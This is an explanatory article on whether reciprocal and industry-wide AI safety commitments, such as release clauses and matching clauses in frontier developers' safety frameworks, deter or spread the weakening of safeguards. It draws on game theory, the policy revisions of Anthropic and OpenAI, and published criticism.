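# Reciprocal and Industry-Wide AI Safety Commitments: Do They Stop Developers from Weakening Their Safeguards?

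## What makes a safety commitment reciprocal

A reciprocal safety commitment is a promise an artificial intelligence company makes about its own safety measures, with content or force that depends on what its competitors do. The companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their ranking changes within weeks. Google led the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis in late October with a model open only to selected users, but its next release, in November, ranked third behind models from the other two. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind.

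### Safety frameworks and how they weaken

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve companies that did so after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The frameworks have different names (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework) but much the same structure. The company names a capability threshold, promises to test whether its models have crossed it, and sets out what it will do if one has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises if-then commitments. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For those models, the company promises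 filters against dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, access controls, and security controls.

Companies write their own safety policies and can rewrite them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and a "living document". The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, the board approves them, and no rival or customer has to agree. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

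Safety commitments have not been entirely voluntary since California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must also keep a framework and, Zhu notes, send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Companies under these rules therefore may not ignore their frameworks, but the Californian law lets developers change theirs without permission as long as they explain the change.

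A weakening is a change that lets a developer do less for safety than it had promised. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and treated a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strict the obligation is (from "must" down to "may"), how much the company discloses, and what it must do in response to a test result. Even a small change in wording can be a weakening. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research went from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from historical ...". Without the number and the baseline years, outsiders lose most of their means of checking whether a model has crossed the threshold.

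Of the 306 material changes that Zhu found to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. The share is 70% without the changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction. The share also covers only existing commitments, and the same revisions added 173 new ones.

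When a company loosens the text of a commitment, it does not necessarily loosen its practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that some edits may correct badly calibrated commitments or change only what the company discloses, and that outsiders can hardly tell which when the company gives no reasons.

In February 2026, in the largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes, it also recast some of its former commitments as recommendations for the whole industry. Its stated reason was that the overall risk depends on what many developers do, not on one. Anthropic used its rivals' conduct to justify changing a promise it had already made, whereas a reciprocal commitment states from the start that a developer's obligations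 depend on what its rivals do.

### Five forms of promise

Suppose a developer plans to let outside testers examine each new model for thirty days before release. It could promise this in at least five ways.

| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional floor | "We will give outside testers thirty days with every new model, whatever other developers do." |
| Release clause | "We will give outside testers thirty days, but may give them less if a rival releases a comparable model without outside testing." |
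| Matching clause | "If a rival gives outside testers sixty days, we will do the same." |
| Joint pledge | "Each of the five companies signing below will give outside testers thirty days." |
| Assurance contract | "This promise of thirty days binds its signers once four of the five largest developers have signed, and binds nobody before then." |

The unconditional floor is not reciprocal and serves here as the point of comparison. Release clauses and matching clauses both set out what a rival's actions permit or require the developer to do, but a release clause can only lower the developer's safeguards and a matching clause can only raise them. If a rival stops outside testing, a release clause lets the developer shorten its own thirty days of testing, to nothing if the clause sets no lower limit, while a matching clause leaves the thirty days unchanged. If a rival doubles its testing to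 sixty days, the matching clause raises the developer's testing period and the release clause has no effect. A company can also combine all three, for example with a floor of ten days, a release clause for the twenty days above it and a matching clause for anything beyond thirty. Anthropic's current policy has matching clauses in an appendix on competitors.

A joint pledge is reciprocal in a looser sense. Each company signs because the others do, but the text usually has no penalties, and one company's breach does not release the others. An assurance contract makes it safer to sign early, because signers are bound only if enough others sign too. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, an American state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote on condition that enough other states promise the same.

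That example comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda that sorts commitments by whether one party or several must consent and whether they are conditional. Under this scheme, the floor is unilateral and unconditional, release and matching clauses are unilateral and conditional, and joint pledges and assurance contracts need several parties. According to the agenda, unilateral conditional commitments are the hardest to construct, probably because they tie the party to more complicated behaviour. They can also achieve things that unconditional ones cannot, and two simple games show when.

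### Two games

Safeguards take time and money, and a developer that adopts them alone may fall behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Game theory has two standard models for this situation, and a conditional promise works much better in one than in the other.

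Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back, meaning keep their costly safeguards, or to weaken them. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. Both tables use the payoffs from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001). These are the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B weakens |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A weakens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

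If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 4 by weakening its own and 3 by keeping them. If B weakens its safeguards, A gets 2 by weakening its own and 1 by keeping them. A does better by weakening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither weakened its safeguards.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, goes back to Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone.

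| | B holds back | B weakens |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A weakens** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by weakening its safeguards if B weakens its own. Both outcomes are stable because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Doubt about what the other will do can prevent the better outcome. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A gets an average of 4*p* from holding back and a certain 3 from weakening, so it should hold back only if *p* is greater than three quarters. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or weaken will therefore weaken, and if the rival reasons the same way, both get 3 when they could have had 4.

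A conditional promise removes the doubt. If A announces that it will hold back as long as B does, and will weaken its safeguards if B weakens, then B gets 4 by holding back and 3 by weakening. B also has good reason to believe A, because once B holds back, A prefers to keep its promise. A no longer risks getting 0, provided it can see what B does and respond in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reaches the same result for players who move in turn: once one hunter has gone for the stag, the other does best to join, so rational players should have no difficulty cooperating.

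In the prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement fails. If B believes A and holds back, A gets 4 by weakening its safeguards but only 3 by keeping its word. B can foresee this, so B weakens its safeguards too. A plain promise does no better. As *Words are not Wind* (2023) explains, a prisoner who believes the other's promise to cooperate still gains by defecting.

A conditional promise that A cannot break would solve the dilemma. If A is compelled to hold back when B does, and only then, B gets 3 for holding back and 2 for weakening, so B holds back. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives this as the standard remedy. But something must enforce the promise, such as a contract with penalties, and a policy that a company's own board can rewrite provides little enforcement.

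Developers can have reason to keep a safety commitment without being compelled to if they expect to face the same choice again. Skyrms supposes that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 60% chance of another, and gives the players two strategies: always weaken safeguards, or retaliate, which means holding back until the other player weakens and always weakening after that. Two retaliators get 7.5 each on average over the whole game. A player who always weakens against a retaliator gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 7, while the retaliator gets 4 in total. Two players who always weaken get 5 each. These payoffs make the repeated game an assurance game, because each strategy is the best reply to itself. With these numbers, that is true only if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

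Frontier developers face each other again with every new model, and a release clause is close to a public statement of the retaliating strategy. But Skyrms stresses that repetition replaces one cooperation problem with another, in which the players still need to trust each other. And a developer that expects the next model or two to settle the race has less reason to fear later retaliation, which weakens the threat when the stakes are highest.

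Whether frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how they rate the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works this out for the choice between building and not building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A lone builder gains *W* with probability 1 − *p*, and with probability *p* it causes a catastrophe and loses *D*. Building while the rival pauses therefore has a negative expected payoff if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a developer thinks the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, this threshold is 10%. The race is an assurance game above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

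Cutting testing from thirty days to ten is a much smaller matter. The developer is fairly certain to gain from releasing earlier, while the added risk is slight and hard to measure, and it may count only part of the harm as its own. A developer could well be in an assurance game over the race as a whole and in a prisoner's dilemma over each separate safeguard.

The distance between rivals also affects whether they race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome when both fear a rival's victory more than the catastrophe, which happens most readily when the two are nearly level. In other cases, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A conditional promise by the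 leader would not stop such a laggard from racing. The model covers states rather than companies, but three developers that swap places within weeks are nearly level too.

Suppose several developers adopt release clauses. Each then has a reason not to weaken its safeguards first, because its rivals may follow at once, and the payoff of 4 it hoped for in the prisoner's dilemma would soon become a 2. But if one developer weakens its safeguards anyway, out of haste or because it never cared much about them, the clauses permit all the others to do the same. Reciprocal commitments could therefore deter developers from weakening their safeguards, or they could spread the weakening from the least committed developer to the rest.

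## The case for commitments that yield when rivals do not comply

A developer that promises to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals do may one day have to stop building new models while the rivals carry on. Some of the people who designed the first safety frameworks think this would make the world less safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised the problem in its 2023 post introducing responsible scaling policies. It wrote that the policies might even increase the risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could (quoted in Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

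METR therefore suggested that developers write an exception into their policies. In some scenarios, a developer could continue its work if it judged the risk from its rivals' work unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

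Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of these policies with METR, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy in February 2026. His post explains the view in more detail than any company document, but he is also defending his own work.

### The marginal-risk argument

Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others train and release models without strong ones. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

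Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk that exists already. The argument for lowering safeguards when a rival lacks them has four premises:

1. A developer should try to reduce the risk to society from all developers' models together, and not just the risk from its own.
2. A rival has built, or will soon build, a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and the careful developer cannot prevent it.
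3. Once the rival has such a model, the careful developer adds little to the total risk by lowering its own safeguards.
4. If the careful developer keeps its safeguards, it falls behind and loses the research and influence with which it could reduce the total risk.

The conclusion is that the careful developer may lower its safeguards, because the total risk will rise only slightly and might even fall.

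People can reject the first premise on moral grounds, for example because they think a company is responsible for the harm its product does, whatever other companies sell. The second premise treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, as does Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis when it refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The fourth premise is a forecast about business and politics.

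The argument depends most on the third premise, that the careful developer adds little risk. Suppose the rival's model alone creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If the careful developer lowers its safeguards and the total rises to 10.5%, even modest benefits from staying at the frontier could outweigh the added half a percentage point. But if each model independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and the careful developer has added nine percentage points. It would then have to show that its research and influence prevent at least that much harm. The type of threat determines which case is closer to the truth.

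Karnofsky's argument rests more on how little a lone pause would achieve than on how small the added risk would be. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, like the laggard in the earlier two-state model, so he doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry today. He also expects that a company that paused to raise the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He thinks the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that drops back loses some of its power to argue for a general slowdown.

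Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which a developer would be right to pause alone, and he would not want Anthropic to press ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. But he objects to promising a unilateral pause in advance. Whether one would help depends on the political climate and on what evidence of danger the company can show, and he has little confidence that anyone can write those conditions down well enough to be bound by them. His predictions about unnamed rivals are plausible but untested, and they concern a situation that Anthropic itself describes as still to come.

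### The release clauses of 2025

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. In version 2.2 (May 2025), this provision is in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes. The only change logged for that version is unrelated, so the footnote dates from version 2.1 (March 2025) or earlier.

The commitments it qualified were strict. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, if a model needed safeguards the company could not provide, even with interim measures, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

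The footnote let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". The justification was a short version of the third premise, that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. In return, the company promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote set no standard of evidence for judging the rival's conduct and no limit on how far the safeguards could fall.

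OpenAI included a more detailed exception in the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

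These conditions specify most of what Anthropic's footnote left open. OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, whereas Anthropic could act on what a rival was about to do. OpenAI's clause also limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but only relative to the rival's. If OpenAI had promised thirty days of outside testing and a rival tested for ten, this limit would let OpenAI cut its testing to eleven days. If the rival did no testing, OpenAI could cut its own to one day. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent such cuts, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

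Other companies made their promises depend on rivals in looser ways. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It named no triggering event or conditions. In its framework of the same month, Meta considered whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, while Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Under tests like these, a rival's release can reduce how much a company's own model adds to what people can already do, so the company can need fewer safeguards without invoking any clause about competitors.

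### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping promises it would have had to keep alone.

The first was that tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could present its evidence and persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models came close to thresholds, and Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, the models did well enough on quick tests that Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after Anthropic turned on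 its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements at all. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, whose top level of security for model weights is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND says that level is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

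According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have reliable security against state attackers ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

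Karnofsky also says that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required it to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think that the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is one employee's account, but it is more credible because it is uncomfortable for the company. It is also one of the better arguments for promises that yield, because when keeping a promise would do too much damage, the people who decide whether it applies have a strong reason to decide that it does not.

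Anthropic already had a release clause in a footnote, so it could have kept the old promises and used the clause when needed. Karnofsky considered this and decided against it, though he does not think it would obviously have been wrong. Employees would have had two incompatible plans, one for what the company could achieve and another for what would make the risk very low. He also doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anyone, given how unclear the evidence was. Other developers might have learned that they could drop commitments as soon as these became inconvenient, without any reaction. METR's exception assumed that a developer could announce an immediate danger and be believed, which he now thinks was too optimistic.

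Karnofsky argues that companies work harder towards goals they can reach. The old policy led Anthropic to build strong defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) for requests about chemical and biological weapons. That took work from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. The goals for the higher thresholds were so far out of reach that the same urgency never developed. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record.

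Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the industry. For AI that automates research, the company's own plans include ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The industry recommendations go much further. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own chief executive could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

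### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

The industry recommendations bind Anthropic only through Appendix A, a table of three situations in which competitors' conduct gives the company additional duties. The appendix first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the three rows have the same wording in version 3.4 (July 2026). Two of them use the term "highly capable" for a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

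| Situation | Trigger | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear evidence about the competitors | Have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
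| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment as needed |
| General improvement | A competitor uses a safeguard that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about the safeguard | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

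The duties to match competitors with strong safety measures and to copy a better safeguard are matching clauses. The duty that applies when Anthropic leads is closer to an unconditional promise that ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic may then resume work even if it still cannot argue that it has contained the risk.

The old footnote and the new appendix treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. Before 2026, Anthropic's duty to pause applied unless the company found that a rival was behaving dangerously. Now a duty to delay applies only if the company has good evidence either that its rivals are well behind or that they are all careful. If it cannot tell, it may continue. Karnofsky defends this choice by arguing that developers know little about their rivals' safeguards or the models rivals use internally, so a promise to pause without proof that rivals were careful could commit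 Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thought wise.

Several situations trigger neither of the two duties to delay. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong measures. It must still try to match the careful rival's safeguards where it can do so at similar cost. In this case, one careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to delay, so the appendix has the same effect as a release clause, although it does not permit Anthropic to lower its safeguards.

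The same is true if both rivals are careful but do not show it convincingly, or if Anthropic leads but lacks clear evidence that others will not soon catch up. The delay duties also do not apply to a model that could help people make biological weapons but does not meet the threshold for automated research, although Anthropic's plans for addressing the weapons risk apply whatever its rivals do. If a rival's safeguard would be much more burdensome for Anthropic than it was for the rival, Anthropic does not have to try to match it.

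In these situations Anthropic may still choose to pause. Version 3.1 (April 2026) made this explicit, and the current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic describes the addition as a clarification that does not significantly change the policy. It creates no new duty, since the company was already free to be careful.

What the policy does require in such cases is an explanation. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report, and it promises to acknowledge there when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, the report must cover four further subjects:

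- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits there are in keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the policy, must also approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the safety officer. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the marginal-risk argument without anyone noticing. But they set no minimum level of safeguards, and everyone who has to approve the decision belongs to Anthropic or its governance structure.

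Karnofsky describes the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions. He thinks solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism, and he rates the appendix's benefits and drawbacks as fairly low. Still, he thinks it might work if every relevant company had similar clauses. If Anthropic found a way to rule out catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, he expects that it would publish the evidence or offer to share it privately. If the other companies did the same, each would have to keep up with the others.

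### Whether the appendix now applies

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the company's other documents. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. On 9 November, it had said in its published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain.

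The two statements are compatible because a company can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Or it could observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

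Anthropic's decision rests on the second route, which makes the link to Appendix A unclear. In version 3.0, the threshold was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under the current wording, the company's pace of progress can meet the threshold even if no particular model does. The appendix still refers to highly capable models, however, so perhaps no duty to delay can apply until Anthropic concludes that a specific model has crossed the threshold. But the duty that applies when Anthropic leads also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", and a decision based on future models could well mean that it expects one soon.

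Anthropic had not settled the question in that filing. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders cannot easily work out the answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from its models was low at that time. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

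METR had access to confidential data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the published version most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. A competitor with a matching clause would have the same difficulty deciding whether Anthropic's models counted.

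If Anthropic decides that it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, its duty as a leader applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Such evidence would be hard to find while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic overtake each other within weeks. The duty to match careful competitors applies only if there is strong evidence about the safeguards of every rival at that level. Without either kind of evidence, the appendix would not require Anthropic to delay. If Anthropic judged the risk across the industry to be high, it could still go ahead by publishing a marginal-risk argument approved by its board and the trust.

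## The case that such clauses lower every developer's safeguards

OpenAI published its release clause on 15 April 2025, and critics objected within a day. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected their reactions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, thought the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards because others have. He also thought that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions and that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused the whole industry of racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting the dangers, but did not explain how the clause would make this worse.

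Other critics were concerned about different parts of the framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad overall to see the update, but wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were dropping risks from their policies just as their models came closer to posing them.

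These brief remarks, together with the much longer criticism of Anthropic's version 3.0 a year later, suggest four ways release clauses could lower safeguards across the industry.

### One careless rival can release everyone else

If several developers have release clauses, one careless rival can release all of them at once. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and developers A, B, C and D score 90, 80, 70 and 30. A, B and C then adopt a rule that they need only stay five points above their weakest rival. That rival is D, so all three drop to 35. The last row of the table adds an unconditional floor of 60.

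| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release clauses | 90 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 67.5 |
| Five points above the weakest rival | 35 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 33.75 |
| The same rule with a floor of 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 52.5 |

The average halves although D has changed nothing, and the most careful developer falls furthest.

The fall continues past 35 only if D weakens its own safeguards in response. Say D competes on speed and wants its safeguards at least ten points lighter than anyone else's. When the others drop to 35, D drops to 25. The others may then drop to 30, so D goes to 20, and so on until almost nothing is left. With the floor of 60, this never starts, because D is already thirty points below the others.

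The example puts safeguards on a single scale, which nobody can really do. It also assumes that D counts as a rival to all three, and that a developer that may lower its safeguards will lower them as far as it can, which is not necessarily true. It ignores what a developer loses by staying at 60 while D is at 30, which is what defenders of release clauses worry about most. It also measures safety by the average. If the danger depends only on the least careful developer, the score that matters is 30 in every row and the clauses do no harm.

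The conditions in OpenAI's clause would not necessarily stop safeguards from falling. The three developers in the example all stay more protective than D, as the clause requires, and still end up at 35. The condition on overall risk is stronger, but each developer would apply it only to its own adjustment. If three developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each considers that negligible, together they add about six. The condition would work better if each developer also had to count the risk from rivals whose commitments would let them lower their safeguards in response.

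The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with rivals because reality "does not grade on a curve". The commenter aysja wrote under Karnofsky's LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises only to be as safe as the least safe company. That is roughly true of Anthropic's duty to delay, which one careless competitor can remove, but not of its safeguards as a whole. Anthropic plans in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to do much better than its worst rival, though by choice and not because of any commitment.

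### The developer decides when its own clause applies

The company that would gain from lowering its safeguards also decides whether a rival has been careless enough to justify doing so. OpenAI promises to confirm this rigorously, but it would do the confirming itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework sets no level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment".

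Mowshowitz similarly objects to Anthropic's standard of a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk, because Anthropic presumably judges its own argument. He adds that even people who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He concedes that if a government were the judge, it would have an arbitrary veto over new models, which it could use as leverage. Until someone finds a process that people can trust, he wants more concrete requirements.

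Karnofsky admitted that he felt enormous pressure to reach convenient conclusions about Anthropic's models. He took this as a reason to remove promises that would do the company great damage, while aysja took it as a reason to doubt that Anthropic can govern itself at all. Without the threat of a pause, the company has less reason to understate a danger, but it is also free to release a dangerous model, and the conflict between safety and commercial success will grow. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and that this does not imply a failure of governance.

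Defenders of these clauses mainly point to publicity. OpenAI must announce an adjustment, and Anthropic must explain a decision based on marginal risk and sometimes submit its risk reports to outside review. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires that review when a report covers a highly capable model and the published text leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within thirty days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers and can request further reviews. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the final report without redactions.

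With that many readers, a false claim about a rival would be risky. But only the board and the trust can stop a release, and only when Anthropic needs their approval. Mowshowitz objects that the policy has no gate before deployment and that the reviews look likely to come too late. Publicity could also help weaker safeguards spread. If A announces that it has lowered its safeguards because of D, B and C learn that a second rival now has weaker safeguards.

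### Safeguards may fall quickly and never return

A release clause lets a developer lower its safeguards but does not oblige it to raise them again. OpenAI's conditions do not require restoring the old level once the rival improves, and neither did Anthropic's old footnote. Suppose D, in the example without a floor, raises its score from 30 to 60. A, B and C, which dropped to 35 after D's lapse, may stay there. If D has a clause of its own, it may now drop to 40, five points above them.

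Habit could make lowered safeguards harder to restore. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argues that if no company has to show that its risks are low before a release, releasing without such proof becomes standard industry practice. Chris Painter of METR told *Time*, in comments Mowshowitz quotes, that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect once Anthropic gave up fixed thresholds, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz also fears that a company with no commitment to pause will not keep itself physically able to do so, and he would make keeping that ability a separate hard commitment.

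The objection was that nothing obliges a developer to restore safeguards it has lowered. Anthropic's answer is its April 2026 note that it may pause even when its appendix on competitors does not require it to, but the note creates no obligation.

Karnofsky offers some evidence that safeguards do not weaken as easily as the critics fear. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on its protections against chemical and biological misuse. He writes that since then, when someone has proposed changing how the filters work or who is exempt from them, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk but does not rule them out. This is one insider's observation, and it concerns safeguards that the company was able to maintain.

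### A promise with an exit may persuade rivals less

A developer that makes sacrifices to hold back shows its rivals that it takes the danger seriously. Its example is weaker if everyone knows that it will stop holding back when the sacrifice becomes large. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden those who want to press ahead. A commenter on Karnofsky's post compares Anthropic to a non-vegan preaching veganism, and doubts that its recommendations for the industry will have much effect when it does not promise to follow them itself.

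Another commenter in that thread compares the old policy to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a first strike does no good, but a credible threat to retaliate may prevent the strike. Similarly, a credible promise to pause might have kept the race from developing, even if keeping the promise looks pointless once the race is under way. The commenter is not sure that it would have worked. The comparison is also weak because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause by one developer helps its rivals. A release clause is closer to a threat of retaliation than Anthropic's promise to pause was.

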